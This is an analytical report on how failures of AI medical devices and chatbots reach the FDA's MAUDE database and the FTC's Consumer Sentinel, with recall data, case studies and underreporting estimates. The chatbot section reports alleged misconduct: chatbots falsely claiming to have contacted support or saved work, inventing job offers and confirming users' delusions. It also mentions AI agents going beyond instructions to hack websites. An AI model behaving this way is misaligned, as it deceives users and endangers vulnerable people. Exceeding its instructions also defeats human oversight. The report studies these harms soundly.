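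The agency also plans to use AEMS for consumer complaints and whistleblower submissions. This could help with AI products, because a patient's complaint that software gives odd answers may fall well short of a reportable event. But AEMS does not change what companies have to report, and faster publication means the public sees reports before anyone has checked them. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner whom Chen quotes, objected that adverse event reporting "should not be a crowdsourcing proposition".

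### What the reports on AI devices contain

MAUDE users cannot simply search for AI, so researchers have to start from a list of AI devices, usually the FDA's own, and match the names or authorization numbers to reports. Their totals vary with the list, the period and the matching method. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, in a dataset of 823 devices. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found 489 reports, which concerned 36 of the 691 devices they examined.

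Most of these products differ greatly from chatbots. About three quarters of the 691 devices that Lin and colleagues studied were for radiology, and only two used generative AI. The reports therefore mainly concern software that measures, classifies or flags something, and a trained professional often reads the result.

#### Two products, most of the reports

Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 percent of the AI reports, compared with about 85 percent for devices without AI. Their own breakdown by product code, the FDA's three-letter label for a type of device, contradicts the first figure. The four largest codes hold 776 of the 943 reports, or 82 percent, so no four devices could account for more than that. They may have meant that 98 percent of the devices had fewer than five reports each, which would fit the breakdown much better.

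The reports are still heavily concentrated, with two devices accounting for 63 percent of the total. A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes in patient samples has 319 reports, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, which consumers use with a phone app, has 275.

Most of the bioMérieux reports are about the system naming the wrong microbe. This mistake can be life-threatening if it leads to the wrong treatment, but Babic and colleagues could not tell from the reports how often it had put a patient's life at risk. They also warn against concluding that the two products are bad. Nobody outside the companies knows how often people use them, and the manufacturers may report problems more diligently than others.

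#### Missing details and misleading labels

The AI reports are less complete than device reports in general. All 943 lacked the location of the event, compared with 90 percent of reports on all devices. The date of the event was missing from 32 percent of the AI reports and 22 percent of all device reports, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30 percent and 13 percent, respectively. These gaps are especially damaging for AI because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients.

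Manufacturers cannot always fill in details missing from these reports. In one report on its glucose monitor, DarioHealth wrote that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff. In another, the user never answered the company's follow-up messages.

The event types in the reports are not much help either. About 91 percent of the AI reports are labeled "malfunction", compared with 77 percent for devices without AI. Some of the AI malfunction reports described user error, including a false reading from an expired test strip. Only two AI reports are labeled "death", both for the glucose monitor. In one, a caller reported a spouse's death and later clarified that it was unrelated to the device. In the other, the caller said that the user had many health problems, and nothing indicated that the device was involved. A search for this label would also miss any death filed under another code.

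Injury reports can be just as hard to interpret. In January 2019, a HeartFlow analysis, which assesses blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan, came back negative for a patient who later had serious chest pain. A new scan showed that the first result was wrong, and HeartFlow traced the error to an analyst, not the software. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" an inaccurate label for this, but user error can make an event reportable, so the company was probably right to file. The weakness is in the event type, which records what happened to the patient but not whether a person or an algorithm was responsible.

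#### How many reports are about the AI?

In an earlier analysis, which Babic and colleagues cite, two researchers read the narratives of 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021 and classified them by what had gone wrong. The most common problem, in 82 percent of the reports, was with the data going into the device, such as an incomplete image. Only 25 reports, or 9 percent, described an error by the algorithm itself. One mammography system accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, so the percentages partly reflect that machine's problems, some of which were mechanical.

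Reports of mistakes in using the devices were rare, but they were more likely to involve harm to a patient than reports of problems with the device. Ten of the 18 reports of mistakes involved harm, compared with 33 of the 248 reports of device problems.

Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports, hospitals and other facilities filed 11, and voluntary reporters filed 14. One anonymous voluntary reporter said that software that recommends insulin doses had lowered patients' blood sugar too aggressively, about twice as fast as at other hospitals, and that one patient had died. The manufacturer could not confirm the events. Nothing in the report suggests that the software had malfunctioned, so a company looking for malfunctions could easily overlook this kind of complaint.

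Reuters later found a similar proportion using a different method. In an investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), its journalists counted at least 1,401 reports on AI devices between 2021 and October 2025. At least 115 of them, or 8 percent, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The two methods are not strictly comparable, but in both cases most reports about AI devices were apparently not about the AI.

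A few reports clearly describe an AI error. One states that Sonio Detect, which helps analyze prenatal ultrasound images, "wrongly labels fetal structures" and associates them with the wrong body parts. The report doesn't mention any harm, and Samsung Medison, which owns the product, said the report does not indicate a safety issue.

Other reports seem to describe a clear failure, but the manufacturer disputes it. At least 16 alleged that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the episodes and told Reuters that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to data display problems and declined to explain fully what had happened in each. Outsiders can't check Medtronic's conclusion because they can see the reports but not the recordings.

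#### Errors that no single report can show

Some failures can't be detected from a single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease. Suppose it gives 100 patients an 80 percent chance each, and only 30 of them have the disease. One healthy patient doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, since an 80 percent chance of disease leaves a 20 percent chance of health. But across the group the device is badly wrong, because about 80 patients should have had the disease.

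A device report covers one patient, so the person who files it would have no reason to suspect that an AI device's accuracy is declining slowly as the mix of patients changes. No one has to report a tool so unhelpful that doctors ignore it, either.

### Did the reports come before the recalls?

If device reports give early warning, they should tend to arrive before a manufacturer recalls the product. Ren and colleagues come closest to testing this. They searched MAUDE and a collection of field safety notices from 18 European countries for each of the 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized between November 1995 and August 2024. In these notices, manufacturers announce a problem and what they are doing about it.

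| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither source | 826 | 22 | 2.7% |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 | 16.7% |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 | 28.0% |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 50.0% |

The study doesn't establish whether the reports and notices in the table came before the recalls, so it doesn't show that they were early warnings. Ren and colleagues counted every report and notice published by the end of August 2024, whatever the date of the recall. Some reports may have come from customers who had just learned of a problem through the recall. A European notice may even announce the same recall to customers in another country. Popular devices are also likely to get more reports, and their faults have more chances to be discovered.

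Even if every report had come before the recall, MAUDE would have missed most of the recalls, since only 14 of the 43 recalled devices had any reports there. It would also have raised many false alarms, because 38 of the 52 devices with reports had not been recalled by the end of the study. Just over half of the recalled devices, 22 of 43, appeared in neither source.

The researchers then used a statistical model to allow for other differences, such as the type of problem and whether the device included hardware. European notices alone were associated with about four times the risk of recall, although the plausible range ran from almost no difference to 13 times the risk. Reports in MAUDE alone were not among the factors linked to a higher risk.

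Eighteen devices in the study had a problem coded as "insufficient information", and manufacturers recalled nine of them. With so few devices, this could be chance, but it is a reason not to dismiss vague reports as harmless. Ren and colleagues suggest that such reports may involve serious malfunctions that nobody described properly.

Lin and colleagues found a similar association in a different set of devices. Manufacturers had recalled 14 of the 36 devices with reports (39 percent) and 26 of the 655 without (4 percent). They did not compare the dates of the reports and recalls either. An AI device can also be recalled for a problem that does not involve its AI. About three quarters of the 113 recalls they listed were for software problems, such as images that could appear flipped and a program that might bring up the wrong patient when comparing scans. Others were for short battery life,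 a cracked probe handle and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans.

Many recalls happen soon after authorization, which is another reason to doubt that public reports prompted them. A study in *JAMA Health Forum*, as summarized by MedTech Dive, linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, and about 43 percent of those recalls came within a year of authorization. A new device has few users at first, and its manufacturer has up to 30 days to file each report. In that first year, a company's own tests and calls from customers probably matter more than a pattern in MAUDE.

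Researchers could answer the question more directly by finding, for each recalled device, the earliest report of the fault behind the recall and comparing the date the FDA received it with the date of the recall. The FDA records both dates, so most of the work would be reading the report narratives, which is manageable with only a few dozen recalled devices.

### The TruDi navigation system

In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to TruDi, a system that helps surgeons see where their instruments are during sinus operations. TruDi had been on sale for about three years by then, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the change, the FDA received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, according to the Reuters investigation that Tuoi Tre News republished.

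The later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most allegedly involved the system giving surgeons the wrong position for instruments inside a patient's head. In one reported case, the surgeon punctured the base of the patient's skull. In two others, patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Reports about TruDi rose from an average of fewer than 3 a year to about 25, roughly a ninefold increase. The product may have become more harmful, or surgeons may have used it much more often. Reuters gives no figures for the number of operations. Reporting habits may also have changed. Integra LifeSciences bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, and a new owner may apply the reporting rules differently. Lawsuits can also prompt reports, and both stroke patients sued in Texas, alleging that the AI had contributed to their injuries.

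Integra responded that the reports show only that "a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. A count of reports does show only that, and the FDA itself cautions that reports can't be used alone to place blame. But many of the narratives go further and describe a specific error in what the system showed the surgeon. These accounts aren't proof, but they give investigators a specific claim to test.

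The second part of the reply is more convincing. Acclarent said the AI identifies parts of a patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Most of the alleged errors concern the position of the instruments, which a navigation system has to track with or without AI. A tracking fault or a mistake in setting up the system before surgery could produce the same reports.

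The lawsuits don't resolve this. One alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Reuters could not verify the claims, partly because a court order restricts access to the supporting records. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two strokes are weaker evidence of a general fault than they would be if different surgeons had operated.

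Better evidence would start with an investigation of each injury. The investigator would need to know which version of the software was running and whether the surgeon was using the AI features. If the system kept a log, the investigator could compare the position it displayed with the location of the damage on later scans. Running the patient's original scan through the software with and without the AI would show whether the AI had changed what the surgeon saw.

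Knowing the number of operations before and after the change would allow report rates to be compared. Reports on rival navigation systems over the same years would help show whether surgeons and companies had become more willing to report in general. If the rate rose only for TruDi, and only at hospitals that had installed the new software, the case against the AI would be much stronger.

Much of this evidence would have to come from Integra and the hospitals, and the FDA needs people who can interpret it. Its main group of AI scientists used to test devices by trying to "break" their models and by checking whether performance declined over time. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of the group's 40 members were laid off or chose to leave in early 2025. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services said that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards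 to AI devices as to any other product and continues to recruit experts.

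## Chatbot complaints in the FTC's Consumer Sentinel

Chatbot companies have no duty to tell the FTC when their products give dangerous advice. Consumer Sentinel's reports about chatbots come from users, their relatives and organizations that forward complaints. Because only law enforcement agencies can access the database, the public sees these reports mainly through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request a federal agency's records. The news outlets Gizmodo and FedScoop each obtained a set of reports this way. Neither could verify the complaints, so the conversations described in them are allegations.

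### How Sentinel handles a report

FedScoop's *OpenAI Data Recovery Denial*, a released file titled after its first entry, shows Sentinel's mix of direct and forwarded complaints. Some entries are letters to the Better Business Bureau, a nonprofit that handles disputes with companies. Others carry headings from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and one includes a note about Tennessee's consumer affairs office. A few summarize an email or letter in the third person.

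The FTC does not reply to each complaint. Its spokesperson, Juliana Henderson, said in FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* that the agency uses them to "help target our investigatory resources" and to tell the public about fraud trends. According to Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026), the agency brought 40 enforcement actions against fraud in fiscal year 2025. Consumers filed 3 million fraud reports in calendar year 2025, or about 75,000 for each action. One case can draw on thousands of complaints, so the ratio doesn't show how many the agency used. Still, someone who reports a single bad conversation with a chatbot has little reason to expect the FTC to bring a case over it.

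Sentinel works best for fraud, because many victims describe the same scheme and often give the same website or phone number. In 2025 scammers sent waves of text messages demanding payment of overdue road tolls. The Sentinel team spent that spring recruiting state motor vehicle and transportation agencies as sources. By summer it had about 40 sources for toll scams from 30 states, according to the FTC's newsletter, and by autumn it had 44 from 34 states. Reports of government impostors rose 40 percent over the year, which the FTC attributes partly to the toll messages.

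Sentinel's data reflected this trend, but the dates don't show that it appeared there first. Staff sought out toll agencies because they already knew about the scam, and adding new sources would by itself have raised the count. Sentinel can also lose sources, as when the FTC announced in spring 2026 that the National Center for Disaster Fraud, a long-standing contributor, had closed.

The released file includes 21 entries about cryptocurrency or investment schemes that used the name of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In March 2025 one person sent about $830 in bitcoin for a token called XAI15B. In May another lost 5,000 USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, to a site selling XAI49Z. Other complainants named XAI80K, XAI27W and XAI28A, and several had found the offer through YouTube. One family gave cashier's checks for $200,000 after a call from someone who sounded exactly like Musk. These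 reports share a method, a lure and a naming pattern, so a reader could have spotted the trend from the complaints alone. Whether the FTC acted on them is not public.

### What the released complaints contain

Gizmodo asked for a year of complaints about ChatGPT and received 93. Its article *'This Was Trauma by Simulation'* includes eight of them, dated February to July 2025, most with the complainant's state and age range.

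The FedScoop file is larger, with about 196 entries: 97 on OpenAI, 50 on xAI, 37 on Anthropic and 12 on the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its entries have no filing dates, and many narratives break off mid-sentence. Most of the dates mentioned in the OpenAI complaints are in July and August 2025. None of the eight complaints Gizmodo printed is recognizable in the file, so neither set is likely to be complete, and adding the two totals would mean little.

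The table below groups the FedScoop entries by main subject. Some entries would fit in two rows, so another reader's counts would differ a little.

| Main subject | Entries |
|---|---|
| Billing, usage limits, accounts and customer support | 65 |
| Scams and lookalike sites using a company's name | 28 |
| False output or failed tasks | 20 |
| Manipulation, secret experiments or psychological harm | 13 |
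| Privacy and data | 11 |
| Disturbing, hateful or sexual output | 9 |
| Withdrawal or downgrading of a model | 9 |
| Stolen ideas and unfair competition | 5 |
| Other, or too short to place | 22 |
| Withheld in full by the FTC | 14 |

At most 42 of the 182 readable entries (23 percent) mainly allege a behavioral failure, meaning false output, manipulation or disturbing output. The number of separate incidents is smaller. One user in Taiwan appears to have sent three of the entries, all about a backup drive wiped after the user followed ChatGPT's instructions.

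#### Billing and service

The largest group of complaints was about common subscription problems. Users could not find the cancel button or hit limits on plans they thought were unlimited. Several of Anthropic's customers said they had bought a year of its chatbot, Claude, when they wanted a month. One blamed a mistranslated button on the Japanese version of the page.

A complaint about service can also report a failure in the chatbot's behavior. One subscriber to OpenAI's $200-a-month plan objected at length to throttling, missing features and incomplete data exports. The subscriber later wrote in the same complaint that the chatbot's mechanical crisis-hotline scripts had made their distress worse and that its faulty advice had damaged computer hardware. A record that classified the complaint only as a subscription problem would miss both claims.

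#### Promises the chatbot could not keep

The complaints about false output include reports of invented legal precedents and unusable code. Two complaints in Gizmodo's set describe ordinary product injuries. In one, a dog got sick after bad feeding advice, and in the other, someone's skin was burned after bad advice on cleaning a washing machine.

A more distinctive complaint, made about several companies' chatbots, is that the chatbot claimed to have done something outside the conversation, or promised to, when it had no means of doing so. A Pennsylvania user with dangerously high blood pressure wrote that in April 2025 ChatGPT repeatedly said it had alerted human support staff and saved hours of the user's writing, when it had done neither. Another user said that ChatGPT spent three months pretending to guide him through a hiring process, wrote two fake job offers and encouraged him to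 show them to his wife. A DeepSeek user went to a hotel to collect a package and cash that the chatbot had promised. A user of Grok, xAI's chatbot, said it falsely claimed to have reported 16 crashes to the company.

These complaints are among the most useful in either set because they describe a specific behavior in three companies' products, and the companies could check each complaint against the conversation log. The complainants also had different goals and lost different things, so they probably weren't copying one another.

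#### Disturbing output

According to one complaint, a parent was discussing a son's death with ChatGPT after the funeral when the chatbot said it had made a joke about sexually assaulting a child. The parent kept screenshots. Three complaints allege that children could access sexual conversations with Ani, a character in the Grok app, even in the app's kid mode. Two of the three have identical wording, so they may not be independent.

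The longest complaint about Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 cites The Atlantic, Rolling Stone and other outlets for its examples. The writer was reacting to a scandal that was already in the news. Such complaints can show public anger, but they come too late to give early warning.

#### Alleged delusions and crises

In March 2025 a mother in Utah told the FTC that her son was having a delusional breakdown. She said ChatGPT was telling him not to take his prescribed medication and that his parents were dangerous. She filed the complaint after failing to find a phone number for OpenAI.

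The next month, a Virginia user in their sixties described weeks of conversations about murder investigations, surveillance and plots to kill them. When the user asked whether these were real, ChatGPT allegedly either said yes or answered in poetic language that seemed to confirm it. The user had been awake for more than 24 hours. A Washington user wrote that ChatGPT had assured them for nearly an hour that they were not hallucinating, then said that those assurances might have been hallucinations.

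The Utah report is the easiest to assess because it came from a relative. A person in the middle of a delusion may see no reason to complain, or may complain about something else. In the FedScoop file, one user alleges a secret experiment on their emotions and offers nearly 5,000 screenshots as evidence. Another, in Taiwan, describes three companies coordinating against the user. That account is implausible as a whole, but an investigator would still need to check its claim that a chatbot helped write a suicide note.

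#### Distress at a model's withdrawal

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed older models, including GPT-4o, from most users' menus. Nine entries are mainly about the loss or downgrading of a model. Five of these are nearly identical letters from users outside the United States, each asking for a 12-month transition and at least 30 days' notice before OpenAI withdraws a major model.

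The shared wording makes these five complaints weak evidence of how many people were affected, but some personal details differ. One user, who had used GPT-4o alongside treatment, reported uncontrollable shaking and said they could eat only soup. Their psychiatrist had to adjust their medication.

These letters object to OpenAI's decision to withdraw a model, so they are not reports of a behavioral failure. They do suggest that some people had become dependent on GPT-4o, and those people might not have reported their dependence while the model was still available. The letters were also late, since they mention that OpenAI had already partly reversed its decision by restoring paying users' access on August 13.

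#### Complaints about the wrong company

Besides the 21 entries about schemes using xAI's name, seven involve other scams, lookalike sites and unrelated businesses. One person paid $358.48 to a site they had mistaken for ChatGPT. Another blamed "DeepSeek R1" for the rising price of an Instagram marketing service. These 28 entries belong in Sentinel, since most describe possible fraud, but they are not evidence about the AI companies' own conduct. The 21 scheme entries make up nearly half of the 46 readable entries filed under xAI. A journalist who reported "50 complaints against xAI" would be counting all 21.

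#### Chatbots as witnesses and ghostwriters

At least eight complainants in the FedScoop file cite a chatbot's admission as proof. One says that three versions of ChatGPT independently confirmed that OpenAI had stolen the user's ideas. Another claims $173,000 in penalties that ChatGPT supposedly acknowledged. A chatbot can produce a confession because the conversation leads toward one, and it generally has no access to company records that could confirm it. Such an admission is therefore poor evidence of what the company did. It is still good evidence of the chatbot's output, which may itself be a failure.

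Chatbots also appear to have drafted some of the complaints. One begins "Here's a version tailored for the FTC complaint", and one of the letters about GPT-4o contains a web link tagged as coming from ChatGPT. This help may have let people complain who would otherwise have struggled to write anything, especially in a second language. But it can also replace a plain account of what happened with headings, legal citations and claims that sound more certain than the person making them is. The most informative sentences are often the least polished, such as the Utah mother's statement of what the chatbot told her son.

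### Were the complaints about delusions an early warning?

The complaints about delusions are the best test of Sentinel as a warning system for AI because the problem later drew wide attention. The table lists the published complaints alongside other events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A mother sues the chatbot company Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide |
| March 2025 | Utah complaint to the FTC |
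| April 2025 | Washington and Virginia complaints; OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update for being too agreeable |
| May 2025 | Rolling Stone reports on people whose relatives developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT |
| August 2025 | OpenAI acknowledges risks to vulnerable users; psychiatric and general press coverage grows |
| September 2025 | FTC opens its inquiry into companion chatbots |
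| December 2025 | Amended lawsuit over one user's delusions |

The Utah complaint came about two months before the Rolling Stone article and five months before OpenAI acknowledged, in a post that Gizmodo quotes, that AI can feel unusually personal to people in distress. By the second half of August, the problem was well known. In Psychiatric Times, *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) listed delusions among the harms of chatbots, and *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025) covered the company's promises to improve crisis detection and make its chatbot less sycophantic.

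The complaint also preceded at least one of the cases that reached court. The amended lawsuit (Tech Justice Law, 2025) describes a man who was still sending ChatGPT 10 to 20 messages a day, all about work, through March 2025. Anything that happened to him later came after the FTC had the Utah mother's report. The broader danger was not new, however, because the Character.AI lawsuit had already linked a chatbot to a user's death.

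By the end of April, the FTC had at least three complaints alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced a user's false beliefs. One employee could have read every complaint about ChatGPT, since Gizmodo's total of 93 in a year works out to fewer than two a week. But the FTC received about 32,000 fraud reports for each of these complaints, so someone would have had to decide to look for them. Three cases also prove little. A counselor told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) in August that even five would not be "enough to make a direct correlation". Still, the three complaints would have justified asking OpenAI what its own records showed.

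The complaints described the chatbot's behavior more accurately than they explained it. They named the right product, and their accounts of a chatbot endorsing a user's beliefs resemble what psychiatrists later described, though the resemblance doesn't verify any individual case. Some complainants made claims about causes that they couldn't check, such as that ChatGPT had intentionally induced delusions.

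There is no public sign that anyone at the FTC acted on the three spring complaints. Henderson did not tell FedScoop whether the agency was using complaints to investigate any particular AI service.

### Did complaints prompt the FTC's investigations?

On September 11, 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. It issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it conduct broad studies with no specific law enforcement purpose. The FTC's announcement does not mention consumer complaints.

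The released complaints also match the inquiry poorly. The people in Gizmodo's delusion cases were mostly adults, while the FTC asked mainly about minors. The three complaints about Ani fit better, and xAI received an order, but these complaints are a small part of the file. The idea for the inquiry also had another documented source. DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025) notes that FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a study of how companion bots affect children's mental health, and that media and government attention had grown since. Complaints may have added to the pressure, but they were not necessary to start the inquiry.

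Complaints look even less likely to have prompted the investigation that the FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026. The Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported that the investigation covers OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, and connected it to the companies' own disclosures that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and hacked outside websites. An ordinary user would never see a model do this during a test. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) adds that the probe began that summer and that the agency declined to comment beyond confirming the subpoenas.

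The subpoenas range more widely. Each is more than 50 pages long and asks for marketing materials, privacy documents and records of security incidents, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. Misleading advertising and misuse of data are common subjects in the FedScoop file, so complaints could have shaped some of the questions even if something else started the investigation. The FTC has not said whether they did.

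On the day the subpoenas went out, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety. State attorneys general can read and contribute to Sentinel, so its reports could have helped them build the case, but Curi's article does not mention any such use.

### Petitions that are also called complaints

In news stories, "a complaint to the FTC" often means an advocacy group's written request for the agency to investigate a company, rather than a consumer's report. The group's lawyers usually cite the laws they believe the company broke, attach evidence such as test conversations, and publish the document themselves. The petitioners may not have been harmed, and the FTC has no deadline for answering comparable to the 120 days NHTSA has for a defect petition. The document that opens a lawsuit is also called a complaint.

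In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and halt further commercial releases of its GPT models. By July the agency was investigating the company, and its questions covered, among other topics, false statements about real people. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked the FTC to investigate chatbots that posed as therapists on Character.AI and Meta's platforms. Three months later, the FTC sent orders about companion chatbots to seven companies, including Character.AI and Meta.

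The June petition matches the 2025 inquiry more closely than the released consumer reports do, though the timing doesn't prove that either petition caused the FTC to act. A petition can give decision-makers a case that already identifies a company and a legal theory, whereas the Utah mother's report depended on someone searching for it. But advocates choose which harms to document, and they could have written about chatbot therapists without knowing that a chatbot was telling a man in Utah to stop his medication.

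## Why most failures are never reported

The Utah mother wrote to the FTC only after failing to find a phone number for OpenAI. Many people in her position probably give up sooner. Studies of fraud and drug reactions usually find that people report about one case in twenty. No one has measured the reporting rate for chatbot failures, but OpenAI's figures on users in distress allow a very rough estimate.

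### How to count reports that nobody filed

Researchers can't tell from a repository alone how likely a harmful event is to be reported, because the repository contains only the events that people reported. They have to count the harmful events some other way and then check how many reached the repository.

A survey is the simplest way to measure underreporting. Keith Anderson used several FTC surveys to produce the 4.8 percent figure for mass-market fraud. According to the FTC's yearly report to Congress, *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), 2.6 percent of victims told a government body and 2.3 percent told a Better Business Bureau. Most of these frauds were small, with a median loss of $100 in the 2017 survey. Surveys also miss anyone who never realized they had been cheated.

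Devesh Raval, an FTC economist, instead used customer records from nine FTC cases to identify victims, then checked how many had complained to the FTC or another organization that contributes complaints to Sentinel. The share was 2.0 percent in cases with an average loss under $1,000 and 6.7 percent in cases with a higher average loss. This method doesn't rely on victims' memories, but it covers only businesses that the FTC had already pursued. Since complaints help the agency choose its targets, reporting may be even rarer for other frauds.

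In medicine, researchers can monitor a group of patients, record every drug reaction, and compare the total with the spontaneous reports. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of underreporting from 12 countries in 2006. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94 percent, according to Lexchin (2015), in *Why are there deadly drugs?* The rates were similar in hospitals and in the community, as Aung, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, point out. Their own review adds several studies of severe reactions, and those results vary much more:

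| Harm | Where the report had to go | Share reported |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-market fraud | Government or a Better Business Bureau | 4.8% |
| Fraud, average loss under $1,000 | Sentinel or its contributors | 2.0% |
| Fraud, average loss over $1,000 | Sentinel or its contributors | 6.7% |
| Drug reactions, median of 37 studies | Spontaneous reporting systems | 6% |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, 674 cases in Canada | National monitoring program | 4% |
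| Anaphylaxis from antimicrobials, 222 cases in Australia | The hospital's own system | 43.7% |
| Severe skin reactions, 81 patients at one Australian center | Not specified | 71.6% |

Severity alone doesn't guarantee a report, since even toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away, can go unreported. Reporting to a system inside your own hospital takes less effort than writing to a national agency, which probably explains part of the spread in reporting propensities. A propensity estimated for one repository and one kind of harm is therefore only a guess when applied to another.

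A company's records can also provide a partial count of harm. NHTSA had about 4.6 percent of the phantom-braking complaints known to either the agency or Tesla. The true rate of reporting to NHTSA was presumably lower, since some drivers told neither.

### Why people stay silent

*Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies of why patients don't report. The most common reason, found in ten of the studies, was ignorance. Patients had not recognized the reaction, did not know they could report it, or did not know how. Between 11 and 73 percent of patients gave such reasons, depending on the study.

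In six studies, between 15 and 36 percent of patients showed what the researchers call "complacency", mostly a belief that regulators allow only safe drugs on the market and already know about any serious reactions. Also in six studies, 4 to 17 percent showed "lethargy", the feeling that reporting takes too much time and work.

Many of the other reasons for not reporting are sensible, though these labels make silence sound like a personal failing. Some patients didn't report because the reaction had gone away or they had stopped taking the medicine. Some thought reporting was the doctor's job, and some had heard nothing back after an earlier report. The regulator loses information each time, but the patient has little to gain from filling in a form.

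The percentages are rough because each study asked different questions. The largest survey, with 4,981 people, had a response rate of 6 percent, and none of the 13 studies described the people who didn't respond. People who ignore a survey may well be the same people who don't file reports, so the true share who can't be bothered to report could be higher.

Doctors have different reasons for not reporting. In one study that Aung and colleagues cite, 76 percent of physicians said they didn't report a reaction because it was already well known, 71 percent because it was too trivial, and 66 percent because they weren't sure the drug had caused it. The reactions most likely to be reported were serious, previously unknown reactions to new drugs, at 81 percent. This is encouraging for early warning, because regulators need those reports most. It may also help explain the low Canadian figure, since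 toxic epidermal necrolysis is a known reaction to some older drugs.

Doubt about the cause is more troubling, because nobody can be sure what caused the first few cases of a new problem, and a doctor who waits to be sure will not report them.

Fraud victims also have to overcome shame. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) describes a man who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings and was too ashamed to tell most of his family. Scammers encourage secrecy as well. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026) describes a complaint written by the child of a woman in her seventies who lost $175,000 to someone posing as Johnny Depp. The impostor told her to keep the payments from her family.

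All of this could apply to chatbots. A user also has to be willing to describe a private conversation to the government. The FTC's complaint site is called ReportFraud.ftc.gov, and a person whose chatbot encouraged a delusion may not think of what happened as fraud.

### Who is missing from the files

The evidence suggests that reporting rates usually differ between groups, which makes a complaint repository a skewed sample of the harm as well as a small one. In Raval's matched records, communities with large minority populations filed fewer complaints than their number of victims would predict. An agency that maps complaints to decide where to look for fraud could therefore neglect the places where victims are least likely to complain.

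Education has a similar effect on drug reports. In all three studies that found a link with education, better-educated patients were more likely to report, according to Costa and colleagues. Single studies linked reporting to higher income, higher social grade and living in a city. Older people reported more in two studies and less in a third.

Age differences are hard to interpret in fraud data too. In 2024, people aged 60 and over filed far more reports per person than younger adults about frauds in which they lost no money, and fewer about frauds in which they did. The FTC allows that older adults may be better at spotting scams or just more willing to report failed ones.

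Some people's losses are recorded only because someone else reports them. Relatives, caregivers or others submitted about 16 percent of the 2024 reports for people aged 80 and over, compared with 2 to 6 percent for younger groups. In that oldest group, the median loss was $6,000 in reports filed by someone else and $1,650 in all reports. An older person who lives alone may have nobody to notice a loss or file on their behalf.

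The design of a complaint form can change who reports. Grosz and Raval studied a redesign that made the FTC's reporting website easier to use. Reports rose substantially, and the share from older adults rose the most. The FTC notes that some of that rise could come from older people who had reported before but left their age blank. Either way, the redesign changed the apparent pattern of fraud without any change in what scammers were doing.

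### What older Americans lose to fraud

The FTC's October 2026 report to Congress shows how much depends on the reporting rate. Older adults reported losing about $3 billion in 2025. The agency estimates that they really lost somewhere between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion, according to Novak. Rijo (2026), in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*, gives the lower figure as $13.3 billion, but the difference barely matters here. Dividing the reported losses by each estimate gives the share of the money that appears in the reports:

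3 ÷ 13.5 = 22 percent

3 ÷ 119.5 = 2.5 percent

These are shares of dollars, not of victims. They also make reporting look rarer than the FTC assumes it is, because the $3 billion includes only losses reported by people who gave their age, and fewer than half of the 2025 fraud reports included one. Before estimating unreported losses, the FTC fills in the missing ages by assuming that people who left them out were about as old as others with similar losses.

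The FTC published its method in detail for 2024, when older adults reported losing $2.4 billion. With the missing ages filled in, and some FBI reports included, the agency's inputs imply a starting total of about $5.3 billion. The calculation then runs roughly like this:

| Size of loss | Losses in the files | Share reported, low estimate | Total, low estimate | Share reported, high estimate | Total, high estimate |
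|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $0.03 billion | 2.0% | $1.7 billion | 2.0% | $1.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $0.22 billion | 6.7% | $3.3 billion | 6.7% | $3.3 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $5.07 billion | 100% | $5.1 billion | 6.7% | $75.7 billion |
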